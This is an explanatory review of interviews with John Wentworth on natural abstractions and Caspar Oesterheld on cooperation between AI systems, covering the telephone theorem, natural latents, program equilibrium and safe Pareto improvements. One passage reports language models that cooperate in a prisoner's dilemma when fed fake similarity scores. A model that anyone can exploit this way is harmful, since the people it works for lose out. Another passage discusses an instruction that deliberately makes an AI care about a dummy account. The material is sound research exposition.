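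Biologists describe the bacterium E. coli as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. When it looks for sugar, it keeps swimming while the concentration rises. If the concentration falls, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tracks the trend through the number of phosphate groups on a surface molecule, which rises or falls with the sugar concentration and returns to a baseline if the concentration stays constant. But the biologists' actual models are equations for chemical reactions, and nobody can point to the part that is a goal or a belief. Wentworth wants a way to get from the equations to the goals and beliefs, and thinks it would also help with neural networks, which are just as opaque.

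For financial markets, the mathematics seemed to exist already. According to coherence theorems, a trader acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function if nobody can extract a sure profit from that trader. Markets are very hard to exploit, so Wentworth looked for a market's utility function. He found that economists had already shown that even ideal markets need not have one, because the prices at which they will trade depend on the path of past trades.

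Filan asked for a numerical example, and Wentworth did not have one ready, but a simple one exists. One trader always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple shares and one third in Google shares, and another does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each. If they are equally rich, the shares trade one for one. If past trades have left the first trader with four fifths of the wealth, an Apple share costs 1.5 Google shares. A utility function over the market's total holdings would allow only one of these prices.

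Wentworth concluded that the theorems misdescribe ideal agents by ignoring history. But a market that behaves like this may not be ideal either. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then a second deal with the roles reversed. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although the two deals together would leave each of them $2 richer. Capable traders would agree in advance to accept both. Wentworth seems to have accepted this argument when a critic put it to him.

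Filan asked whether powerful AI might resemble an ideal agent more than a bacterium, which would be a reason to study the ideal directly. Wentworth replied that ideal agency is a limit that real agents approach, humans more closely than bacteria and bacteria more closely than rocks. Researchers need hints about the mathematics of that limit, and they get them from real agents, especially ones that don't fit the existing theory.

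Wentworth uses the term "selection theorems" for results about the properties that evolution or training tends to produce. One such property is modularity. Organisms and trained networks often have parts that interact more internally than with one another. Filan's own research measured modularity in neural networks with standard tools for graphs, which Wentworth called hacky. He would prefer a measure of the information flowing between parts, but nobody has a good one. When Filan suggested that this ruled out theorems about true modularity, Wentworth replied that theorems were possible but would assume a lot and prove little.

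### The hypothesis

Any definition of an agent needs a Cartesian boundary between the agent and its environment. Physics contains no such boundary, so Wentworth thinks the boundary is an abstraction and that a theory of agents needs a theory of abstraction. Filan doubted this, since "agent" is also a word, but nobody needs the philosophy of language to study agents. Wentworth granted that physicists had defined force and pressure without a theory of abstraction, and that agency might be similar. But such definitions take a long time to find, and he expected a general theory to speed up the search.

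His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts:

1. The physical world has a broad class of abstractions that many kinds of minds will converge on.
2. These are, for the most part, the abstractions that humans use.
3. They come mostly from information that is still relevant far away.

The hypothesis would help explain how babies learn words. A million-bit image has 2^1,000,000 possible values, and a concept of "apple" could include or exclude each one separately. Learning the right concept by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, but a baby needs only one or two. Babies must already favour certain concepts, and those could be natural abstractions.

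Wentworth pointed out that a system can perform well without using natural abstractions. For example, it could encrypt its input and decrypt the result before output, so that everything in between looks like noise. He expects the pressure towards natural abstractions to come from robustness, because strategies that survive small changes in the data or the system should tend to use them. As a possible sign of this, Filan mentioned that neural networks can memorise images of random pixels with random labels, but take longer to do so than to learn real images. Wentworth did not discuss this. The evidence is weak, because random images contain no regularities, so a network can only memorise them.

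### Information at a distance

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that the two are conditionally independent given the blanket. Wentworth pictures a series of nested blankets, like larger and larger shells around a water bottle. Physical influences travel through neighbouring regions, so any influence from the bottle that reaches the tenth shell has passed through the ninth.

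Each shell can lose information about the bottle but cannot add any. The amount of information can't fall below zero, so the losses must eventually shrink towards zero, and whatever remains must pass from shell to shell almost perfectly. In the limit of infinite distance, only perfectly conserved information survives, which is Wentworth's telephone theorem.

For example, suppose a line of messengers passes on two independent random bits. Each messenger copies the first bit exactly but flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit matches its original value with probability ½(1 + 0.8ⁿ).

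| Steps | Chance that the second bit matches its origin | Information left about the original second bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.531 bits |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.079 bits |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.0001 bits |

Someone twenty steps away learns almost nothing from the second bit, so only the first can serve as an abstraction. Similarly, about six numbers describe a water bottle's position and orientation, and someone across the room can ignore the states of its many particles.

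Statistics offers another route to the same idea. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything some measurements reveal about an unknown quantity. To estimate a coin's bias, for instance, one needs only the numbers of heads and tails. According to the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, under certain technical conditions, repeated independent measurements have a summary of fixed size only if their distribution belongs to the exponential family,

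p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(η(θ) · T(x)) / Z(θ),

where θ is the unknown quantity, the summary is the sum of T(x) over all the measurements, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The family includes the bell curve and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics. Wentworth generalised the theorem to large causal graphs, with exceptions for a limited number of variables, and took it as a hint that abstractions should use exponential families. But the theorem assumes that a small summary exists, which is the very thing a theory of abstraction should explain. Wentworth later agreed that this was a big gap.

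### Filan's counterexamples

Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Different information travels in each direction, so it's unclear what "the" abstraction of the house would be. Wentworth answered that one can draw the blankets along either direction and get a different abstraction for each. In newer versions of the theorem, one instead looks for regions that share information, such as the cone of air that carries the episode. This resolves the example, but it means an abstraction belongs to a region as well as to an object.

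Filan next raised the case of whales, which people once classed as fish, and suggested that a concept people change their minds about may never have been natural. Wentworth replied that the hypothesis allows some human concepts not to be natural, but that this wasn't an example. He thinks of concepts as clusters of similar things, with whales at the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Grouping whales with fish is more useful for studying body shape, while grouping them with mammals is more useful for studying genes or metabolism. Filan objected that biologists are not unsure whether whales are fish. Wentworth said that biologists mostly care about questions like those about genes and metabolism, and that the underlying categories don't exclude each other. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If the best cluster depends on what one wants to know, two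 minds with different interests could disagree about whales without their disagreement being evidence against the hypothesis.

Wentworth conceded that the theory does not cover mathematical concepts such as groups, which seem as natural as any others. He hoped that someone would extend it with category theory, but doubted that anyone alive understood category theory well enough to do so. He had earlier classed agency as a mathematical abstraction, so the theory also leaves out the concept he most wants to define.

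### Uncertainty in a deterministic world

The longest dispute began when Filan asked whether the theory depends on probability. Wentworth said it does. Filan, who accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and believes physics is deterministic, wanted to know where the probabilities come from.

Wentworth's first answer was chaos. Each time billiard balls collide, any error about their directions roughly doubles, so a tiny uncertainty soon becomes total. Filan asked why anyone would be uncertain to begin with. Wentworth said that rulers and eyes have limited precision, so many different arrangements of the balls look the same to an observer. Filan objected that in many-worlds physics two different states never evolve into the same state. Wentworth answered this objection by pointing out that the states merge only in the step from the balls to the observations, while the balls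 themselves can keep evolving with different states staying different.

Filan pointed out that observers are physical systems too. If chaos makes the balls' later positions depend so finely on where they started, the balls are in effect measuring their initial state extremely well, and he wondered why he wasn't doing the same. Wentworth first said only that we observe that people don't do this. His better answer was that a system can store only so much information. The first ten digits of a chaotic system's state may come to depend on a hundred digits of its initial state, but ten digits can't store a hundred digits of information. Similarly, the atoms in Filan's body can't record their own states and those of everything else, unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure.

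Filan suggested that it might, since the universe is supposed to have begun in a low-entropy state, which sounds easy to describe. Wentworth said he did not know of any such result, and they moved on. Physicists generally agree with Filan that the early universe had low entropy, but this probably isn't enough to make the objection work. Low entropy means fewer possible exact states, but there can still be far more of them than a human body could tell apart. Even if the initial quantum state were simple, an observer in a many-worlds universe would not know which branch he was in.

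The probabilities in Wentworth's theory therefore describe what observers don't know, but chaos keeps abstractions from depending much on the observer. If errors double at each collision, an observer whose instruments are a thousand times more precise can predict only about ten more collisions. So even very different observers lose track of the same details at nearly the same time and are left with the same conserved quantities.

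### Impact and human values

Filan compared the hypothesis with Alex Turner's attainable utility preservation, which measures an action's impact by how much it changes the ability of agents with many different goals to achieve those goals. Wentworth thought the two were directly related. He reasoned that most goals concern distant things, because most of the world is far from any given agent, and that an agent can influence those things only through information that travels that far.

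Wentworth did not think limiting impact would solve alignment. In Filan's example, someone asks an AI system for a material that is very hard to make. A low-impact system would make as little of it as possible. Filan proposed gradually raising the permitted impact until there was enough. Wentworth answered that the person asking presumably wants to do something important with the material, and the system would try to prevent that too.

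Filan also asked why people can't just tell an AI system what they value. Wentworth replied that people are bad at knowing what they want (he was "extremely skeptical" of anyone who says their favourite food is kale salad) and can't list everything they take for granted. For example, someone who asks an AI how to make a material won't think to tell it not to cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process. Wentworth aims for a full account of human values because it keeps his attention on the hard problems, but he would be happy with less, such as a system that reliably accepts correction.

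The natural abstraction hypothesis bears most directly on what values are about. Filan treated values as a function that gives each possible world a number, so that he could defer to an AI system with the same function and better beliefs. Wentworth objected that people value things in their own model of the world, such as trees and windows. People had values long before anyone knew of quantum fields. The hypothesis is a reason to expect that an AI system's model will also contain something that corresponds to a tree, though it might not.

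In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, Wentworth still hopes to find a suitable concept inside an AI system and redirect the system's planning towards it. One commenter argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI system might not share them. Another doubted that a mind has a single place where one could insert a new goal. A third replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, which suggests that the ability to plan is at least partly separate from the goals.

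### From infinite limits to natural latents

In 2023, other alignment researchers examined Wentworth's mathematics in detail. They mostly liked the aim, but thought he had overstated his results. The telephone theorem is about infinite distance, while useful abstractions work over finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. In the message example, if the second bit flips only once in a million steps, it is still almost perfectly reliable after twenty steps, but the theorem excludes it because its information is lost in the limit. A related theorem needed infinitely many variables, and one critic complained that it couldn't explain anything about windows because there are only finitely many of them.

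Wentworth agreed this was a serious problem and admitted the finite case had proved harder than he expected. He also withdrew a claim that his theorems nearly proved that distant summaries are small. He conceded less about rigour, saying he wanted to find the right ideas quickly and that polishing the wrong ones would waste time. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he had warned readers to expect subtle errors in his proofs. That post defines an abstraction as information one could recover after repeatedly erasing parts of a system and redrawing them at random to fit the rest.

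His later work largely answers the objection about infinity. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable.
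- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us almost no information about the details of a distant one.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he chooses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If it is, each of X₁ and X₂ determines it, and since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, his must determine it too. Conversely, Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee must hold in both cases, so she must be able to work hers out from either part alone.

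The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch almost always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

The definition gives sensible answers for the messengers at finite distances. Between the origin and the twentieth step, the first bit is a natural latent to within 0.0001 bits. Between the origin and the first step, it fails mediation by 0.531 bits, because the second bit also carries information between them. The pair of original bits satisfies mediation there but fails redundancy by 0.469 bits. But if the second bit flips only once in a million steps, the pair is a natural latent over twenty steps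 to within about 0.0003 bits.

One remaining objection is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. Suppose two particles are either both near a point on the left or both near a point on the right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. If we instead describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, only the midpoint reveals the side, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replies that physical locality favours some divisions over others, but physicists often use midpoints.

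Information theory also doesn't account for how hard information is to extract, so it treats an encrypted message as equivalent to the original. Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's that nobody could feasibly compute. Wentworth accepted this criticism in 2023. *The Plan* still lists how minds represent abstractions and what laws relate abstractions to one another as open questions.

There may also be too many natural latents. Robert Adragna, who studied the hypothesis on an agent foundations fellowship, points out that every subset of a collection of dogs may share information of its own. A collection of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI system to learn "dog" rather than a concept for one of those subsets.

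### Do neural networks share concepts?

Wentworth began developing the theory to test the hypothesis, but by 2023 he had run only small checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He told Filan that he hoped the field would settle on shared foundations within five to ten years, after which many more people could contribute. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up this hope, and put the chance of a good outcome from AI below one half. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. It lists work by Garrabrant and Mayer among the results, which fits Wentworth's remark to Filan that he and Garrabrant reached the same problem from different directions.

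Most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as convergence towards a shared statistical model of reality, which is close to the first part of Wentworth's hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite the proposal in support, along with engineers' success in merging parts of different networks.

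Later work has narrowed the claim. The most robust similarity is local, meaning that different networks tend to represent the same items as most similar to a given item. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity changed both the scale and the kind of property being compared at the same time. One would expect local similarity if networks found the same clusters, and Wentworth takes words to refer to clusters.

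*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and finds that they are most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an answer. They are also more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained models scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity and trained ones only 0.612, so a high score can come from shared architecture rather than anything the models have learned about the world.

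These results don't refute Wentworth's hypothesis, which is about the concepts minds use, not how they reason with them. Two people can share the concept of a whale and draw different conclusions about whales. But his plan for alignment requires an AI system to share concepts such as human values, which are much further from the raw input than the features these models have in common.

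## Caspar Oesterheld on cooperation between AI systems

Caspar Oesterheld studies how AI systems built by different people interact. At the time of both interviews he was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and assistant director of its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which his supervisor, Vincent Conitzer, directs.

Much of this work starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff.

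| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Oesterheld is mainly concerned about conflict between governments or companies that leave some decisions to AI systems, such as a territorial dispute in which one side threatens to use nuclear weapons. In October 2023, Filan asked why people couldn't just build AI systems that do what their owners want and have them solve such problems. Oesterheld thought this would work for well-defined technical problems, such as finding equilibria faster. But even an extremely capable system can end up in a bad equilibrium,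 because each player in it is already responding as well as possible to the others.

Filan suggested that in real life the players would negotiate or set up a way to enforce an agreement. Oesterheld mostly agreed for games with one obviously good outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma. He worried more about asymmetric games with many equilibria, where each player prefers a different one and nobody knows which to aim for.

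### Programs that read each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. The oldest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. But the players have to agree on the exact text, because a single extra space makes both programs defect.

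A sturdier program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". A proof of P would make both programs cooperate, so the condition holds and the proof exists. Filan compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy in the February 2026 episode, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One has to choose the right prophecy, because two programs that defect when they find a proof of defection will defect against each other.

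Proofs about the other program are hard to find if it is a large neural network. Oesterheld's alternative, from 2019, is to run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that always did this would run each other forever, so his program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 0.05. Otherwise it gives its own code to the opponent's program as input, runs that program, and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, each runs the other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates outright. All the programs before it in the chain copy that choice, so both players always cooperate. With a probability of 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

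A program that always defects against this one gets 3 with probability 0.05 and 1 with probability 0.95, for an average of 1.1. An opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 1.1 + 0.9p, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2.

### Filan's questions about simulation

Filan thought the long chain was wasteful. Lowering the probability from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the defector's payoff to 1.02 but lengthen the average chain to 100 programs, whereas the proof-based program has no such trade-off. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested a compiler that recognises what two such programs will do and skips to the answer.

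He was also confident that the two kinds of program would cooperate with each other. One simple proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so the statement is easy to prove. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does the simulating one.

Filan found it "pretty sad" that the simulating program cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3. Oesterheld wasn't sure this was a mistake. An opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that checks how its opponent treats the second, and so on. Exploiting CooperateBot would then mean losing the second program's cooperation. Filan replied that most things, such as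 his water bottle, are not testing anyone, and that people do submit bad programs to tournaments. Oesterheld agreed about tournaments, guessing that perhaps 30% of entries fundamentally don't work.

It is hard to write a program that exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates with a copy of itself. Filan suggested one that first tries to prove "if I defect, the other will still cooperate", and defects if it succeeds. Oesterheld found this more principled than existing tricks, but said that to predict a copy, the program must show that the copy won't find such a proof. A proof system that can't prove its own consistency can't show this, because it can't rule out proving something false. An earlier program, PrudentBot, avoids a similar problem by using a stronger proof system for part of its reasoning. For programs that simulate their opponents, Filan couldn't say what the test should be, since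 running the opponent against a program that defects means running it against a different program.

### More than two players

A more basic limit is that the simulating program can run only one other program. With three players, it would have to run two, and each of those would run two more. Even if each program has a 5% chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 others on average, so the process usually never ends.

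*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this with a shared list of random numbers. If the first number is below 0.05, a program acts at once. Otherwise it deletes that number and runs all the programs on the rest of the list. Because they share the list, they all stop at the same number. By deleting more numbers, a program can also work out what every program would have done at earlier steps, which lets it follow any strategy for a repeated game. It could presumably test for CooperateBot by defecting at one simulated step and checking whether the opponent retaliates at the next.

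One of their examples shows why the programs need this much information. Three players get 6 each if they all cooperate, but the second player can get 11 by defecting. The defector still gets 8 if only one of the others punishes it, but gets 5 if both do, so both have to know who defected first.

Filan worried that the scheme requires everyone to use the same random numbers in the same way. Oesterheld replied that the programs would still stop if their cutoffs differed slightly. When Filan asked about players who use different public lists, Oesterheld said the programs would stop at a point where both lists gave the signal. In a note added to the transcript at 2:00:06, he says this answer was wrong. Each program passes its own list to the programs it runs, so the simulations stop as usual and are consistent with one another, but the players' final actions are uncorrelated, just as they would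 be without a shared list.

Without shared randomness, a player can get away with defecting occasionally. One opponent's simulations may show the defection while the other's don't, so the two fail to punish it together. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulating programs without shared randomness can't achieve everything that programs comparing their texts can.

With shared randomness, the players can achieve any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. Oesterheld has "very mixed feelings" about such results because they also allow many bad outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player could always cooperate and get 1.2, while the other cooperates only 60% of the time and gets 2.4. The exploited player still prefers this to mutual defection. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements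 in open-source bargaining*, readable code might also make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld's proposal for games like these, the safe Pareto improvement, doesn't require choosing an equilibrium. It changes the game so that no player does worse, however the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, who can demand the desert or yield it. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

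| With armies | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also do without armies and send only their leaders to make any demands. The payoffs would be the same, except that rival demands would give each country 1 instead of causing a war. But a country that disarms alone gets −5, so neither will disarm.

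The parliaments can improve on this by telling their commissions to raise no army and to treat rival demands as being as bad as war. For the commissions, the new game has the same payoffs as the old one, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, two leaders now claim the same desert instead, and each country actually gets 1. All other outcomes stay the same. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, which open-source programs could guarantee.

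If each commission demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in sixteen and each country's average payoff would be 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. But the parliaments can see that the change is safe without knowing these probabilities.

In the interview, Oesterheld gave an example in which only one side needs to act. Someone threatens to report a man's online bank account unless the AI system that manages his money pays $20. The man openly sets up a dummy account and tells the system to care about it as much as it did about the real one, and to ignore threats against the real one. A threat against the dummy account is just as likely to succeed as the old threat was, so the blackmailer is no worse off. But if the system refuses to pay, the man loses only an account he never cared about. Filan pointed out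 that this means deliberately misaligning the system with its owner, which could easily go wrong if the owner doesn't know what situations the system will face. Oesterheld expected that in practice owners would give a more general instruction and let the system work out the details.

### Choosing an improvement, and trusting it

Filan asked whether the players would fight over which improvement to adopt. In the desert example, the countries could agree that if both demand the desert, they split it, or that a particular country gets all of it. Oesterheld said that in some games this conflict makes safe improvements useless. They still help if the outcome they replace is worse for both players than any efficient agreement. A country gets 0 if it yields the desert and −3 if there is war, so it could let its rival choose the improvement and still do better than in a war.

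This still looked like ordinary bargaining to Filan, since a player could threaten war to get the improvement it preferred. Oesterheld contrasted it with two founders dividing the shares of a company. A founder who accepts a share that makes the company barely worthwhile gains almost nothing, whereas a country that accepts its least favourite improvement still avoids a war. This shows that a cautious player has a good option, but not that ambitious players will take it, so it only partly answers Filan's objection.

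Filan also raised Vojta Kovarik's criticism that the prospect of an improvement might change how the representatives play. Oesterheld agreed that this is a real limitation. If the man with the bank account can choose among ten AI systems, the dummy account gives him a reason to hire one that rarely gives in to threats. The blackmailer can't tell which system the man would otherwise have hired, and so should refuse to go along with the scheme. Oesterheld thought the scheme could still work if there were a visible default, such as a system the man already uses in situations where no such scheme is possible.

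Later papers describe more ways to make these improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that "renegotiate", replacing an inefficient outcome with one that is better for both players. In November, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players first play a symbolic game with tokens, whose result determines what they do in the real one. In their version of the game of chicken, each player gets −9 in a crash. By agreeing on side payments, the players can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5, which raises −9 to −2 and keeps the highest payoff at 5. Side payments made such improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If outsiders can also bet on the result, an improvement exists in almost any game that isn't purely competitive.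 But having more improvements to choose from doesn't help players agree on one.

### Cooperating with similar agents

If letting players read each other's code creates too many equilibria, showing them less may help. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and four colleagues consider agents that see only a single number measuring how different they are.

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a threshold, and cooperates if the number they see is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. A player who lowers their threshold to 0.9 creates a gap of 0.1, so they defect 20% of the time and gain 0.2. But the other player now defects 10% of the time, so the first player also loses 0.2. The first player gains nothing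 overall by deviating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and it becomes strict if cooperation is worth any more than this.

With the right measure of difference, this approach can produce every outcome that full transparency can. But for some symmetric games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the paper shows that natural measures lead to only one best equilibrium payoff, the same for both players. Filan noted that the players get better results with less information.

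Filan was uneasy about agents that cooperate only with their own kind. Oesterheld answered that the only similarity that matters is in how the agents approach the game. Hair colour is irrelevant, and even sharing 99% of their code may not be enough, since the other 1% may determine whether they cooperate. Filan then asked about two agents that both want to cooperate but would respond differently if cooperation failed. Oesterheld said that a similarity measure could exclude this difference by comparing only how the agents treat similar opponents.

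Filan had also noticed that if the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero, the players defect at least half the time, however narrow the curve is. Oesterheld replied that this depends on the payoffs, and that evenly spread noise allows full cooperation even if it ranges from 0 to 100,000. The shape of the noise matters because, when a threshold is above the peak of a bell curve, a player who lowers it a little moves towards more common values, and so gains more from defecting than they lose from the other player's response.

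The paper also tests whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. In the experiment, cooperating means computing a complicated function, which the networks have to learn. The researchers train each network in turn to do as well as possible against the other. Networks that start with random settings learn to defect, because resembling an opponent that ignores resemblance gains them nothing. The researchers therefore first train each network separately to cooperate with copies of itself and to do well against random opponents. Pairs of these networks start out almost fully cooperative and settle at a partly cooperative equilibrium as they train against each other.

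Filan asked why the networks don't become more cooperative, since each has a reason to resemble the other. Oesterheld suspected that they don't react strongly enough to small differences at first, so each can defect a little more without being punished. Once both have become less cooperative, neither has a reason to go back. He had also tried LOLA, a method in which each network accounts for how its actions affect what the other learns, but couldn't get it to work reliably.

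Language models allow a more direct test. In August 2026, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues published *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, in which they told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma and ran ten trials at each similarity score. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so in 70% of trials, but it never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

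Some models treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this reasoning favours cooperation when the score is above 50%. But the source of the score made little difference, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to random scores. According to Oesterheld, random scores are no reason to cooperate, so anyone who could supply a false score could exploit these models.

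### Reasoning from inside and outside

Oesterheld thinks it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, but agents that follow standard theories of learning learn not to. He developed bounded rational inductive agents with Abram Demski and Conitzer partly to fix this. Such an agent holds an auction among hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and bids the reward it predicts. The agent follows the highest bidder that can afford its bid, charges it that amount and pays it the actual reward, so hypotheses that overestimate their rewards run out of money. When two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a hypothesis that recommends defection never earns the reward of 3 for defecting while the other agent cooperates, because the same hypothesis wins the other agent's auction at the same time and both defect. Both agents therefore learn to cooperate. But if the matching hypotheses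 can choose independently of each other, for instance by randomising, cooperation can break down. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect.

At the end of the 2023 interview, Oesterheld explained how his papers fit together. In his work on bounded rational inductive agents, he takes the agent's perspective and studies how it should learn and choose. In his work on similarity and safe improvements, he takes the perspective of a person deciding what program or instructions to give an agent. He finds the second perspective easier because it replaces a hard philosophical question, how to reason when others can read your mind, with an ordinary game between the people who write the programs. But the two perspectives may not agree. In 2026 he told Filan that programs that merely check whether they are identical aren't rational themselves, and that how the two perspectives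 relate is still unsettled.

Filan asked whether safe improvements were just a roundabout way of reaching functional decision theory, Kosoy's other name for UDT. Oesterheld thought they might be. An ideal agent of this kind might treat threats against a dummy account like threats against the real one, without being told to. But the theory isn't fully specified for situations with several agents, and he said it is very unclear what it would recommend when there are many equilibria.
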